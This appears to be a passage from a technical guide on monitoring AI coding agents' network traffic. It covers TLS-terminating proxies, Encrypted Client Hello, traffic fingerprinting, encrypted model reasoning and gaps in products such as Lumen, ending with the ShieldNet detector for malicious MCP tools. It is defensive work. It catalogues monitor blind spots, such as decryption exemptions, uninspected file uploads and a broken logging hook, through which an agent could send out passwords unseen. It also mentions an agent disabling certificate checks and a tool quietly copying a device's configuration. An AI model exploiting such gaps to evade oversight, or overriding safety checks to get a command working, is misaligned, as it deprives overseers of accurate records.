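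Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the site name that this filter checks, so the proxy can read only a public name, typically the hosting provider's. A list of forbidden sites therefore lets them through, and a list of permitted sites normally blocks permitted sites too, because the public name isn't on it. If the defender adds the public name to restore access, the agent can reach every site that uses it.

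The IETF published Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in March 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its formal standards. ECH works only if both the site and the client support it. Sites usually publish their ECH keys in the domain name system, so a defender can look up the records of the services an agent uses to see which ones support it. The defender can also check the agent's ClientHello for the ECH extension, but finding it doesn't prove that the agent is using ECH, because the extension may be a dummy.

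Rescorla and colleagues suggest that companies disable ECH through group policy on the machines they manage, which works if the client obeys the policy. A defender who controls name lookups can also withhold the ECH keys, although a client may have one built in. The other option is to terminate TLS with a proxy that doesn't support ECH. The proxy answers the outer ClientHello, and the client can retry without ECH if it accepts the proxy's certificate for the public name, but otherwise the connection fails.

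### What traffic patterns reveal

Even without a server name, the destination address and traffic pattern can reveal a lot. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of agents that employees run without approval, lists four limits of network monitoring: it doesn't identify the process, it misses laptops away from the company network, it misses models that run locally, and it can't see server names hidden by ECH. A proxy on the agent's own machine largely avoids the first two limits because it can look up the process and travels with the laptop, but the other two still apply.

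Canale and Soulis also tested whether behaviour alone can identify an agent. They ran their test five times on one Windows workstation, with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads. Some of the ordinary workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same program as an agent but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules, based on whether a process had an outside connection on port 443 and a shell among its descendants, both flagged every twin. Their own tool, Agent Detector, also checked whether the destination was a known AI service. It flagged no twins and detected every agent in most runs.

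Agent Detector identified services from the machine's cache of recent name lookups and from address ranges that providers reserve for their models. If a provider shared addresses with other sites, it could identify the service only while the name remained in the cache, for one to five minutes. An agent that connected intermittently appeared in about one scan in three. A transparent proxy records connections continuously, so it does not miss connections between scans, but it still needs a way to identify the service.

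Their two rules ignored the size and timing of packets, from which other researchers have extracted much more. Canale and Soulis report four results:

- Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of the replies that AI assistants streamed to users, and inferred the topic of 53%.
- Whisper Leak inferred the topics of prompts from packet sizes and timing, across 28 models.
- AgentPrint identified which agent had produced a recording of traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866.
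- A large benchmark of traffic fingerprinting identified the model in use with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, which is the average of the accuracy for each model.

An F1 score combines precision, the share of identifications that are correct, with recall, the share of an agent's recordings that the system finds. If the two were equal, an F1 of 0.866 would mean that about one identification in seven was wrong. That is reliable enough to suggest where a defender should look, but not to block connections automatically. The score measures how well AgentPrint tells agents apart from each other, not how well it tells an agent from an ordinary build script. Canale and Soulis leave that comparison, with real agents and richer traffic features, to future work.

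An observer can sometimes reconstruct replies without decrypting them. The provider streams each reply in small pieces, and the length of each encrypted piece reveals roughly how many characters it contains. Because ordinary language is predictable, a long series of these lengths sometimes narrows the possibilities to a plausible sentence. The result is still a guess, and padding the pieces would make it less accurate.

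A request reveals much less to an observer. The agent sends the 40 KiB body of the model call (A) all at once, and TLS divides it into records by size, so any other body of the same size would produce records of the same lengths. By comparing successive model calls, an observer could estimate how much text the last command added to the conversation, but not what the text was.

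## Decrypting on the machine: local TLS termination and what it breaks

A defender can't tell from the size and timing of encrypted records whether the upload (C) is a test log or a list of passwords. A proxy on the agent's machine can read the file if it terminates TLS, whether the agent's settings or the operating system routed the connection to it. The client then has to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the server's. Some clients refuse, and those that accept it rely on the proxy to verify the server's identity.

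### Two handshakes in place of one

For the model call (A), termination goes as follows:

1. The proxy learns the name api.provider.example from the agent's CONNECT request or, if the connection was redirected, from the SNI. It checks the name against its list of permitted hosts.
2. It opens its own TLS connection to the provider and checks the provider's real certificate against its own list of trusted CAs.
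3. It creates a certificate for api.provider.example and signs it with the private key of a local CA, which should exist only on this machine.
4. It completes the agent's handshake with this certificate. The agent accepts it because it trusts the local CA.
5. The agent encrypts its request with keys it shares with the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, reads it, encrypts it again with the keys it shares with the provider and sends it on. The reply takes the same route back.

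Some proxies complete the TLS handshake with the agent before they contact the server. *Haystack* (Razaghpanah, Vallina-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) describes a traffic monitor for Android phones whose proxy contacts the server first. This order is safer because the proxy can refuse the connection before the agent has sent anything if the server's certificate is bad.

A terminating proxy can also change what it forwards. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes how Hermes, an AI agent that can run its commands in a Docker container, uses this to protect credentials. The container holds only stand-in tokens. When a request for a permitted host arrives, the proxy finds the token in its headers, replaces it with the real credential and forwards the request. An agent that follows a planted instruction to send out its credentials can leak only the stand-in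 tokens, which don't work outside that proxy.

Replacing a stand-in credential with the real one fails for services such as Amazon's Bedrock, where the client uses its secret to sign each request. The proxy can still read these requests and forward them unchanged, but it can't turn a signature made with a stand-in into a valid one. Hermes therefore leaves the real credentials for such services in the container if the user has supplied them, and displays a warning.

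### The log of a decrypted request

The log below shows what a terminating proxy could record for the model call and the upload. The 40 KiB body is the one from the earlier logs, and the other details are invented.

| Field | Model call (A) | File upload (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Request | POST https://api.provider.example/v1/responses | PUT https://files.example/accounts/8841/notes.txt |
| Credential | Authorization header, removed before storage | Authorization header, removed before storage |
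| Request body | 40,960 bytes: instructions, bug report, source files | 20,139 bytes: a list of database passwords |
| Status | 200 | 201 |
| Reply | Request to run a package installation, with call identifier call_17 | Confirmation that the file was stored |

The configured proxy's log contained only a host, a port and byte counts for the upload. With local TLS termination, the log also contains the account number and the text of the file. The defender can check whether account 8841 belongs to the company or to a stranger, and can read the file to determine whether the upload was acceptable.

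A real capture looks much the same. McCanna, in *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, ran Claude Code through mitmproxy and asked it to fetch a web page. The log shows a GET request to the site itself, with one header that identifies the client as Claude Code and another that lists Markdown as preferred over HTML. The log also contains the model calls and some usage reports to Datadog, a monitoring company. Claude Code's web fetch therefore runs on the user's machine, unlike its web search (E), and a local proxy can record the page that came back.

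A proxy that can read all traffic may still log little of it. Nous Research lists per-request records for connections to permitted hosts, credential replacements and refusals. It warns in its documentation that an agent could hide stolen data in the body of a request to a permitted host, and that the proxy would log the request but not block it. To stop the upload (C), a proxy has to hold the request while something examines the body, as AgentBouncer's proxy does.

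### Programs that don't know the local CA

Installing the local CA in the operating system's trust store is often not enough, because many programs use a list of their own. Firefox has one, and so do Java runtimes. Some Rust programs have a list compiled into them that no outside setting can extend. Hermes sets a separate environment variable for each common client:

| Client | Variable | Effect on the client's list of CAs |
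|---|---|---|
| Python requests | REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE | Replaces it |
| Python's ssl module and other programs that use OpenSSL | SSL_CERT_FILE | Replaces it |
| curl | CURL_CA_BUNDLE | Replaces it |
| Node.js | NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS | Adds to it |

Replacing the list of trusted CAs has a different effect from adding to it when a connection doesn't go through the proxy. If the replacement file contains only the local CA, curl rejects every real certificate, so a direct connection fails. Node.js still trusts the public CAs and would connect. Hermes reduces this difference with an option that makes Node.js use OpenSSL's list, but a program can still supply its own. A firewall rule that blocks direct connections is a better remedy because it doesn't depend on which certificates a program accepts. Replacing the list also causes a problem if the defender exempts a host from decryption, because curl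 will reject that host's real certificate unless the file includes the public CAs.

When the local CA is missing, the tool typically reports that it can't verify the certificate or find its issuer. The proxy's log shows a server name and a failed handshake, perhaps with an "unknown_ca" alert, but no HTTP request. The operator should find out which list of trusted CAs the program reads and add the local CA there. A developer in a hurry may turn off certificate checking instead, and so may a coding agent trying to get its command to work. The error then disappears, but the program accepts a certificate from anyone, including on connections that don't pass through the proxy.

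Containers produce the same error because a container has its own file system and usually its own environment variables, so a CA installed on the host is absent inside it. If the agent builds a new container image during its task, the package manager in that build may fail even though the same command worked in the agent's shell. Hermes mounts the CA's certificate in the container as a read-only file and sets the variables when the container starts. If the errors persist, Nous Research advises checking for the file and for the variables, which a container's start-up script may have removed.

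By default, Hermes refuses to start a container when the proxy isn't running or when the user's own settings would override the proxy variables. An operator can turn this protection off so that tools keep working when the proxy is unavailable, but the container then connects directly with the real credentials and Hermes only logs a warning.

Adding the CA to one program at a time takes more work than installing it for the whole machine, but it limits the damage if someone steals the CA's key. McCanna set the variables only for the Claude Code process, so the user's browser never trusted the proxy.

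### Pinning, client certificates and missing features

Some programs refuse the proxy's certificate even when the local CA is on the list of CAs they trust, because they use certificate pinning, which accepts only particular keys or issuers for a server. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) note in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* that Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped pin checks when the certificate led back to a CA that an administrator had added, rather than one that came with the browser or operating system. Other programs may not make this exception.

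*AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) describes two signs of certificate pinning. The tool either refuses the handshake with a certificate error, or completes it and drops the connection before sending a request. A tool also refuses the handshake when the proxy's CA is missing from its trust list. To distinguish pinning from a missing CA, an operator can run a simple test client that uses the same trust list. If the test client connects through the proxy and the tool doesn't, the tool probably pins its certificates. The operator can then ask the vendor for a way to add a CA, replace the tool, block it, or let its connections through without decrypting them.

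Pinning may be less common than people assume. Xiong and colleagues used mitmproxy to inspect the traffic of 324 apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset and found no certificate rejections at any of the 336 hosts the apps contacted. Of the 201 connections with errors, 165 failed because of temporary problems between the headset and the proxy, and the rest had ordinary interruptions. These results may not apply to command-line tools, so a defender still has to test the programs an agent uses.

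Client certificates cause a failure between the proxy and the server. Some servers, especially inside companies, require the client to prove its identity with its own certificate, which it does by signing a record of the handshake. The client signs its handshake with the proxy, so the proxy can't reuse that signature in its separate handshake with the server. The operator sees the agent connect to the proxy and the server reject the proxy's connection, while the tool may report a gateway error or a failed login. The operator can give the proxy the client's certificate and private key for that host, if the proxy supports this, but the proxy then holds another secret that an attacker would want. The operator can instead choose not to decrypt connections to that host.

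The proxy may also lack a protocol feature that one end requires. Haystack's proxy supported only one TLS extension, the SNI, so it failed with clients or servers that needed any other. Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, found a product that closed the connection whenever the server didn't support the client's newest version of TLS, even if both supported an older one. Such failures usually appear as a handshake error with no mention of certificates. The operator can compare a direct test connection with a proxied one, then update the proxy. If the proxy waits for a streamed model reply to finish before forwarding it, the agent may appear to hang or may time out.

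### The exemption list

When a tool fails behind the proxy, the quickest fix is to exempt the host it contacts from decryption. The tool then receives the server's real certificate and works again, but the proxy can no longer read traffic to that host.

An exemption can cover much more than the connection that failed. Suppose a backup program pins the certificate of files.example and the operator exempts that host. The upload (C) goes to the same host from a different program, so the exemption hides its contents too. A narrower exemption would apply only to the backup program, running under its own user account, and leave the agent's uploads readable. If the proxy can't tell the two programs apart, the operator may have to give up either the backup program or a readable log.

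Haystack created exemptions automatically. After a failed handshake, it let the app's connections bypass the TLS proxy for five minutes, then tried to decrypt them again in case the failure had been temporary. Razaghpanah and colleagues report that apps recovered well from the failures. Haystack also recorded which apps refused interception, which was useful for studying how well apps protected their traffic.

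This was a reasonable choice for a research tool that about 450 volunteers had installed on their own phones. In a security monitor, it would let the monitored program decide whether anyone reads its traffic, because a program can make a handshake fail by rejecting the certificate. Five minutes is also a long time when the upload (C) takes one second. A defender should therefore keep blocking a connection that can't be decrypted until a person approves an exemption. Each exemption should name the program, host, reason and expiry date, and the proxy should still log the size and destination of the traffic it lets through.

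Some exemptions from decryption are deliberate. Wilkens, Haas and colleagues (2021) argue in *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* that an ordinary company should let its employees keep their privacy on sites that are unlikely to endanger the network. This argument is stronger for people than for agents. A proxy that handles only the agent's processes has little reason to exempt an employee's bank, because the agent shouldn't be contacting it.

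Even if the list is short, the defender has to decide how to report traffic that nobody read. Xiong and colleagues classify any connection they can't decrypt as unknown, not as harmless. They compared the data headset apps sent with the apps' privacy disclosures and found at least one undisclosed type of data in 188 of the 324 apps. They call this a lower bound, in part because an app might have sent nothing when it detected the proxy, or sent its traffic by another route. In either case, there would be no connection to count, although their screen recordings show no sign that this happened. Another 77 apps sent no traffic during the 20-minute tests.

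The figure is a lower bound only if the reported violations are real, and four of the ten developers who replied to the reports disputed the classification of some of the data. The principle is still sound, and a defender can apply it to an agent. If the log has gaps, the defender can't conclude from it that no passwords left the machine. A more accurate report would be, for example, that 180 decrypted requests contained no passwords and that the agent sent 3 MB of unknown content to two exempted hosts.

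### Measurements of intercepted connections

Interception can also weaken connections that appear to work. In the largest measurement, Durumeric and colleagues analysed 7.75 billion TLS handshakes from 2015 and 2016, observed at Mozilla's update servers, a group of shopping sites and Cloudflare, which delivers content for many websites. Browsers state their name and version in an HTTP header, and each browser has a characteristic ClientHello. If the header named Chrome but the ClientHello offered a feature that Chrome had never supported, something had probably intercepted the connection. For Mozilla's servers, which only certain versions of Firefox contact, the researchers checked the ClientHello alone.

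They then graded the security of each intercepted connection and compared that grade with the one the browser would have received on its own. They counted a connection as severely broken if a network attacker could have intercepted and decrypted it.

| Place of measurement | Share of connections intercepted | Less secure as a result | Severely broken | More secure as a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
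| Firefox updates | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

The last three columns are shares of the intercepted connections. The results were much worse for intercepted connections that reached the shopping sites through a company's network device. Of these, 62.3% became less secure and 58.1% were severely broken.

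The interception rates are less certain than they look. The method misses a proxy that copies the browser's ClientHello, and it can count a program that pretends to be a browser as an intercepted browser. The initial estimate at Cloudflare was 31%, which Durumeric and colleagues reduced to 10.9% by excluding suspicious traffic and restricting the analysis to large US networks.

They also tested 12 network devices, of which 11 weakened connections in their default configuration and five introduced severe vulnerabilities. Of 20 antivirus and similar products that ran on the user's own machine, 18 weakened connections and ten introduced severe vulnerabilities. These local products are the closer comparison for an agent monitor. Durumeric and colleagues urged antivirus companies to reconsider interception, partly because their software can already read a browser's memory and files. The same argument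 favours library probes for monitoring an agent, at least where the probes support the agent's build and the defender doesn't need to block requests.

Waked and colleagues examined the network devices in more detail between July 2017 and March 2018. They put each of 13 products, with its TLS proxy on default settings, between a test browser and a web server that presented faulty certificates. Four products didn't check certificates at all, and one of those still didn't after the testers enabled the check. Each of three products came with a CA key that was the same in every installation, so anyone with a copy of the product could impersonate any website to its users.

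In their tests, four products accepted a server certificate with a 512-bit key, which an attacker can easily break, and issued the browser a new certificate with a 2,048-bit key. Even a browser that checks for weak keys could not detect the original one.

Reporting the faults had little effect. Some companies changed nothing, and one of Cisco's updates accepted expired intermediate certificates that the previous version had blocked.

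These results are old, but no comparable field measurement from 2025 or 2026 seems to have replaced them. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026), which describes a proxy on the user's own machine, still cites the 4 to 10% figure from 2017. Some of the faults are less likely now. For example, a proxy that offers only TLS 1.3 can't negotiate the broken ciphers that accounted for many of the poor grades. But newer protocols don't fix a proxy that skips certificate checks or leaves its CA key readable, so current products may still be unsafe.

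### What a better product can't remove

Many of these faults are specific to particular products, and their developers could fix them. Others are inherent in the design, so a defender has to manage them even with an excellent proxy.

The first is that the proxy checks the server on the client's behalf. The client sees only the certificate the proxy issued, so its checks no longer apply to the real server. Browsers maintain lists of revoked certificates and may require certificates to appear in public logs, which make wrongly issued ones easier to discover. None of the products Durumeric and colleagues tested performed these checks, not even the few with top grades. They suggested that proxies could pass the server's certificate on to the browser, or that TLS libraries could include the checks, and warned that in practice neither side was doing them.

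The second is custody of the CA's private key. Anyone who has it can issue a certificate for any site that the client will accept. An attacker who can also redirect the client's traffic can then read and change it. Hermes creates the key on the host, never copies it into the container and lets only the owner's account read it. Many of the appliances were less careful. In seven of the 13, every user account on the device could read the key file. One of the seven files was encrypted, but Waked and colleagues guessed the passphrase, "trend", with a list of English words. (The manufacturer was Trend Micro.)

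Restricting the key file to one account doesn't help if the agent runs under that account. mitmproxy keeps its CA in the home directory of the user who starts it, so a coding agent started by that user can normally read the key. A defender should run the proxy under a separate account or put the agent in a container, as Hermes does. However, Hermes issues its CA for ten years and has no command to replace it, so a stolen key could remain useful for a long time unless someone removes the CA from every client that trusts it. A CA that expires after a few weeks would shorten that period, if the defender can automate its replacement.

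The third is the log. McCanna's transcript contained the token that Claude Code uses to make model calls, and anyone who obtained it could have made calls at the user's expense. Removing the Authorization header is not enough, because some providers use other headers. Google's Gemini interface also accepts the key in the URL, so even a log that contains only URLs can include a working credential.

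The request bodies are harder to clean. They contain source code, private documents and whatever the agent has read, and agents such as Codex resend the whole conversation with every model call. If the agent reads a password after the tenth of a hundred calls, the log may contain 90 copies of it. A defender can reduce the exposure by storing only the new part of each request, deleting old records promptly and keeping the log where the agent can't read it. The defender also has to monitor the right log. The Hermes release that Nous Research documents creates a file called audit.log, but a monitoring system connected to it would never raise an alert, because the file stays empty and that release's version of the proxy writes everything to a different log.

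Finally, the proxy is one more program with access to all the traffic, and it needs updates like any other. Durumeric and colleagues counted ten published vulnerabilities in Avast's antivirus software within eight months. One of them, in the code that checks certificates, let an attacker run code on the user's machine by presenting a specially made certificate.

Researchers have proposed designs that give the monitor less power. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot, 2020) identifies 19 uses for which access to the plaintext still matters and compares the proposals on 27 criteria. The paper favors giving a monitor only the access it needs, such as permission to read a URL but not the body, or to read the traffic but not change it. A custom CA gives the monitor full access with little oversight. But the paper concludes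 that the general-purpose alternatives serve none of the uses well. Several change TLS itself, and a defender can't make a model provider adopt a modified protocol.

Wilkens and colleagues propose an alternative that works with ordinary TLS. The client connects directly to the server, checks the real certificate itself and sends a copy of its session keys to a monitor, which decrypts the traffic as it passes. In their tests, the monitor had to hold the traffic for only 40 milliseconds to decrypt 99.99% of connections. This design needs no local CA, and the client can withhold the keys for private connections. It therefore suits a trustworthy agent program better than an unknown package, which could withhold the keys to hide a harmful upload.

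### Testing whether a proxy is strict enough

The usual reply to the 2017 and 2018 studies is that they show what careless companies sold, and that a well-maintained proxy can check certificates as strictly as a client. Virus Bulletin's *Security products and HTTPS* (2017) took roughly this view, arguing that an organisation may reasonably intercept its users' traffic if it does so well and the users have another connection for private matters. US-CERT (2017), the US government's computer emergency team, was more cautious and advised organisations to weigh the benefits and risks before adopting interception products.

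TLS allows a proxy to be strict, and three of the 32 products that Durumeric and colleagues tested received top grades for their handshakes. But a developer's assurance is weak evidence that a proxy is strict. *Explicit QUIC Proxies* states that its proxy follows the 2017 recommendations and validates certificates properly. The products that failed in 2018 were also supposed to check certificates, and the manual for one described a key generated during installation, although the key was ready-made.

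Waked and colleagues provide a good model for checking such a claim. They first confirmed that Firefox rejected all their faulty certificates, then presented the same certificates through each proxy. The proxy should close the connection. If it replaces the faulty certificate with a valid one, the client is worse off than it would be without the proxy.

Expired and self-signed certificates make an easy first test, and badssl.com has examples of both. But several products passed these tests and failed harder ones. Only three of the 13 products rejected a revoked certificate, and all 13 accepted a certificate that violated a restriction on the names its issuer could certify. A thorough test would also cover weak keys and outdated signature methods, and check that the proxy rejects an outside server whose certificate is signed by the local CA. The tester should clear any stored certificates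 between runs, because two products cached earlier ones and didn't detect that the certificate had changed.

The tester also has to know which program produced the result. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) describes a web page that tests whether a browser refuses bad certificates, including one with no proof that it appears in the public logs. Without a proxy, all the standard browsers refused them. Behind a terminating proxy, the browser may receive a new, valid certificate instead. Unless the test detects the interception first, the test will record the proxy's failure as the browser's.

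An agent's proxy should be compared with the programs the agent runs. Durumeric and colleagues compared proxies with browsers, which are unusually strict clients. In their Cloudflare data, 14% of intercepted connections became more secure, mostly because the proxy stood in for an outdated browser. Programs other than browsers can be much weaker. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025) reports that many household devices accepted certificates that mitmproxy had substituted for the real ones. A strict proxy would make such clients more secure.

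A defender should therefore run the tests on the agent program, the package manager and the other common tools, first directly and then through the proxy. If the proxy accepts anything that one of these programs would reject, it has made that program's connections less safe. As Cisco's update shows, a good result doesn't last, so the defender should repeat the tests whenever the proxy, its TLS library or its list of trusted CAs changes.

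## What decrypted traffic still does not show

If the proxy passes these tests and every program the agent runs accepts its certificate, the defender can read all the HTTPS traffic that leaves the machine. The log can still be incomplete, because a model call may refer to text that only the provider can read, and some actions never cross the network. Even when an upload is fully readable, the defender may not be able to tell whether it is part of the task or a leak.

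### From bytes to a conversation

To read the model call (A), a monitor has to undo several layers of encoding besides TLS. HTTP/2, which many clients use, can mix pieces of several requests on one connection. It also shortens headers by letting each side replace a header it has already sent with a short number, and both sides keep a table of what the numbers mean. A terminating proxy has this table because it is one end of the connection. A library probe that starts partway through a connection misses the earlier entries and may be unable to read a request's path until the agent reconnects.

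The client or server may also have compressed the body, and some programs, such as Cursor, use binary formats. Without the vendor's description of the format, a monitor may find readable phrases in a message but be unable to identify which of them is a command.

Streamed replies arrive in fragments. In the example streams in Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block of a reply opens, receives its text in a series of small events and then closes. OpenAI's replies work similarly, and *Responses API streaming*, a guide on OpenAI's developer forum, tells developers to join the fragments in order of sequence number. The last event for each piece repeats that piece's complete text, so a monitor that only keeps records can wait for it. A monitor that checked each fragment separately could miss a password split across two of them.

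A monitor that blocks harmful replies can't wait for the last event in the stream, because the client would already have the text. Lumen, a monitoring product from the security company Wazuh, therefore holds back part of the stream and forwards only text that its proxy has already found to be clean, according to Wazuh's *Local proxy & autoconfig*.

Each model call repeats the conversation history, so a hidden instruction that the agent reads early in a long session appears in every later call. A monitor that blocked every request containing it would end the session. Lumen applies its full rules only to the newest user message. It checks tool results with the rules it uses for model replies, since a fetched page may contain planted instructions, and it logs earlier turns without blocking them.

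### Conversations that the provider stores

Some model calls no longer contain the conversation history. OpenAI lets a client send only the new part of a conversation, with the identifier of the previous response. Google offers the same for its Gemini models, and its newer interface stores the history by default. With this feature, the call after the 40 KiB one might contain only 2 KiB of test output and an identifier. A monitor that started late could not recover the earlier commands from that call.

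OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* describes how an agent can send only new items over a WebSocket, a connection that starts with one HTTP request and then stays open for messages in both directions. OpenAI says this makes runs with 20 or more tool calls up to about 40% faster, which gives agent developers a good reason to adopt it. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar mode.

A single connection to OpenAI can carry up to 16 responses at once, with their events interleaved. A conversation can also branch, so two later responses can share the same history. A monitor has to sort the events by stream label, save each response under its identifier and trace the identifiers back to the start of the conversation. A tool that parses only ordinary HTTP would record the opening request and little else.

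If the monitor misses the beginning of a conversation, the provider may still have it. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and displays them in a dashboard. Google keeps them for 55 days for paying customers and one day for others. But a client can turn this storage off. OpenAI's server then holds the state of a WebSocket conversation only in memory, so a monitor on the agent's machine may have the only lasting record outside the agent.

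Requests can also refer to other stored material. OpenAI's *WebSocket events* lists three ways to give the model a file: its content, a URL or the identifier of a file uploaded earlier. If a request contains only the identifier, the defender has to find the earlier upload to see the file, and that upload may have come from another machine.

When a conversation grows too long, OpenAI can replace older parts with an encrypted item, as happens in Codex. This item may contain the definitions of tools that a developer added during the conversation. The model can then call a tool that no readable part of the request defines. A monitor that compares tool calls with the tools listed in the same request would wrongly treat the tool as unknown, so it should keep its own list of tools from the start of the session.

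### Encrypted reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't return their models' full reasoning in readable form. The table summarises what a monitor can find in the decrypted traffic.

| Provider | Readable reasoning | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary, which newer models omit unless the client requests it | In a signature field that the client sends back |
| OpenAI | A summary, only if the client requests it | In reasoning items, which the client receives and sends back when the provider stores nothing |
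| Google | A summary, only if the client requests it | In a signature that the client sends back, unless Google stores the conversation |

At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary of a model's reasoning. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, omit the summary by default. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before it can get summaries from the latest models. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes the signatures as encrypted representations of the model's reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese version of its guide to thinking models, the signature is always present, even when the summary is empty.

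A defender who wants the summaries should therefore check whether the agent requests them. A summary may suggest why the model asked for an upload, but it leaves out detail, and the defender can't compare it with the original.

Encrypted reasoning also limits what a proxy can safely change. For example, an operator might add a rule mid-session that removes a password from an earlier message. On recent Claude models, Anthropic checks whether the text before each piece of reasoning has changed, and the request may fail. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI instead discards the reasoning that follows the change and reports this in its response. A proxy that removes secrets should therefore replace each one the first time it appears and make exactly the same replacement in every later call.

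### What Lumen relays unread

Lumen gets plaintext without a local CA. Its setup program changes the provider's address in each tool's settings to an address on the same machine. The tool sends its requests there unencrypted, and Lumen opens the encrypted connection to the provider. This works only for tools that have this setting and use it.

Wazuh publishes a long list of what Lumen misses. Lumen recognises model calls by their path and inspects them. It does not inspect or record the other calls it relays to the provider, including those for files, images, audio, batches of requests and OpenAI's stored conversations. Wazuh acknowledges that some of these calls carry prompts or file contents.

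This gap matters more when requests use file identifiers, because an agent could upload a list of passwords to the provider's file service and then refer to the file by its identifier in a model call. Lumen would inspect the model call but have no record of the upload. A defender can block the file and batch services for agents that don't need them, or at least log the path, size and time of each call.

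Lumen also relays any request body larger than 8 MB without inspecting it, though it records that it skipped one. A single tool result can exceed that limit, since OpenAI accepts tool results of more than 10 million characters. Lumen refuses WebSocket connections with an error message, which inconveniences the user but prevents WebSocket traffic from passing through unnoticed.

Lumen passes reasoning and tool-call arguments through untouched, even in the replies it inspects. For Claude Code, it checks the arguments with hooks, small programs that the agent runs at fixed points. One hook checks the user's prompt, another a tool call before it runs, and a third the result before the model reads it. The third hook can hide a malicious page from the model but can't undo a command that has already run.

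In Lumen 2.7.0 and earlier, the third hook tried to read the result from a field that Claude Code doesn't send, so it inspected and recorded nothing. A defender could have discovered this by having the agent print a known string and checking the log for it.

Lumen captures nothing from Claude Desktop's chat and Cowork modes or from the ChatGPT desktop application, because they never send their traffic to it. In Claude Desktop's coding tab, it captures prompts and tool calls but not the model's replies. Wazuh's conclusion that after setup "developer AI traffic on the machine is monitored" is therefore too broad for a defender to rely on.

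### Actions that never reach the proxy

For local actions such as the file deletion (D), Lumen offers a wrapper that runs between the agent and a tool server and reads their messages. Lumen's setup program finds the servers and prints the necessary command, which a person has to apply. The wrapper records the deletion request and the server's answer, but the defender still needs the system-call log to check which files the server deleted.

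For the web search (E), the amount of detail in the decrypted traffic depends on what the agent requested. OpenAI's reply includes an item for each tool that ran on its servers, but it adds the sources of a web search, the output of executed code or the text found in stored files only if the client asks for them. Where the agent allows it, the defender should configure it to request these details.

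A provider can also connect directly to a remote tool server. The agent supplies the server's address and credentials in the model call, but the provider's connection to the server does not pass through the customer's machine. If the tool server changes a customer database, the local log contains only the provider's account of the call. The audit log of the database or the tool server is better evidence of what changed.

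A cloud-hosted agent does nearly all its work away from the local machine. Google's *Background execution* describes tasks that continue on Google's servers after the client receives an identifier. A local proxy would record only the initial request, the client's later status checks and any result the client downloads. If another machine downloads the result, the proxy won't record it.

Google has to store background tasks so that clients can retrieve them, including the tool calls and their results. A defender can collect these records if the monitor has logged the task's identifier, but on the free tier the records expire after a day. Changes to a company's code or documents should also appear in the audit logs of the services that hold them. Those logs may record only the account the agent used, so it helps to give each agent its own account.

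### One upload, two tasks

Suppose the account that received the database passwords in the upload (C) belongs to the company. The request could be identical whether the user asked the agent to move the passwords to the company's file store or only to fix the date parser. In the second case, the agent had no reason to send them.

The monitor therefore needs the task as well as the file, which is why AgentBouncer gives its arbiter both. The task is usually in the model call, but the monitor has to match it to the right upload. Even with both, the monitor may not be able to tell whether the user would approve the upload. For example, a user who asks an agent to send the test logs to a supplier may not know that one of them contains a password.

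The file itself may also be unreadable, because a program can encrypt it before uploading it, for instance to make an ordinary backup. The proxy then decrypts the request but not the file inside it. The system-call log may still contain the names of the files the program opened beforehand.

Knowing the model's plan doesn't reveal everything that happens either, because a tool can do more than the model asked. In one test, a user asked an agent for the local time in India, and the model called a tool named get_current_time. The tool returned the correct time, but it also sent dozens of requests to a device on the internal network, using a protocol for managing network equipment, to copy the device's configuration. Neither the model's request nor the tool's answer showed this extra traffic.

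### ShieldNet: adding packets to the decrypted requests

The time tool comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldNet*, which describes a detector for malicious tools of this kind. HTTPS decryption alone would have missed the attack, because the tool's requests to the device didn't use HTTPS. ShieldNet therefore combines a terminating proxy with a recording of every packet on the machine's network interface. It works as follows:

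1. The proxy decrypts HTTP and HTTPS requests and replies. A firewall rule blocks HTTP/3.
2. A parser turns the recorded packets into a list of events, such as name lookups, TLS handshakes, pings and database connections. Each event has a time, a type, addresses and ports.
3. ShieldNet inserts the decrypted requests and replies into this list by time. It keeps the packet events too, because matching each packet to one request is sometimes ambiguous.
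4. It writes the list as text, with one event per line, and gives it to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model answers "benign" or names a type of attack.

In live use, ShieldNet examines the latest 100 events after every 50 new ones. It raises an alert but doesn't hold the traffic.

To test the detector, Yuan and colleagues collected real MCP servers and had a coding agent insert attack code into their tools without changing the tools' names, descriptions or normal results. The attacks covered 29 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, including scanning internal networks and uploading to cloud storage. The dataset has 109 servers, 984 tools and 19,961 combinations of server, tool and technique, although a comparison elsewhere in the paper lists 122 servers and 1,105 tools. The researchers trained the small model on about 6,000 separate samples.

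The baselines included three scanners that examine tools without running them, and GPT models that read only the tools' inputs and outputs. Two intrusion-detection systems, Suricata and Safe-NID, examined the recorded traffic. Other baselines were models without special training that read ShieldNet's list of events. The first two columns of results are for whole tools, and a tool counts as flagged if any of its runs is flagged. The last column is the extra time per run.

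| Method | What it examines | False-alarm rate | F1 | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs | Tool, without running it | 6.8% | 0.164 | – |
| Cisco AI | Tool, without running it | 0.9% | 0.029 | – |
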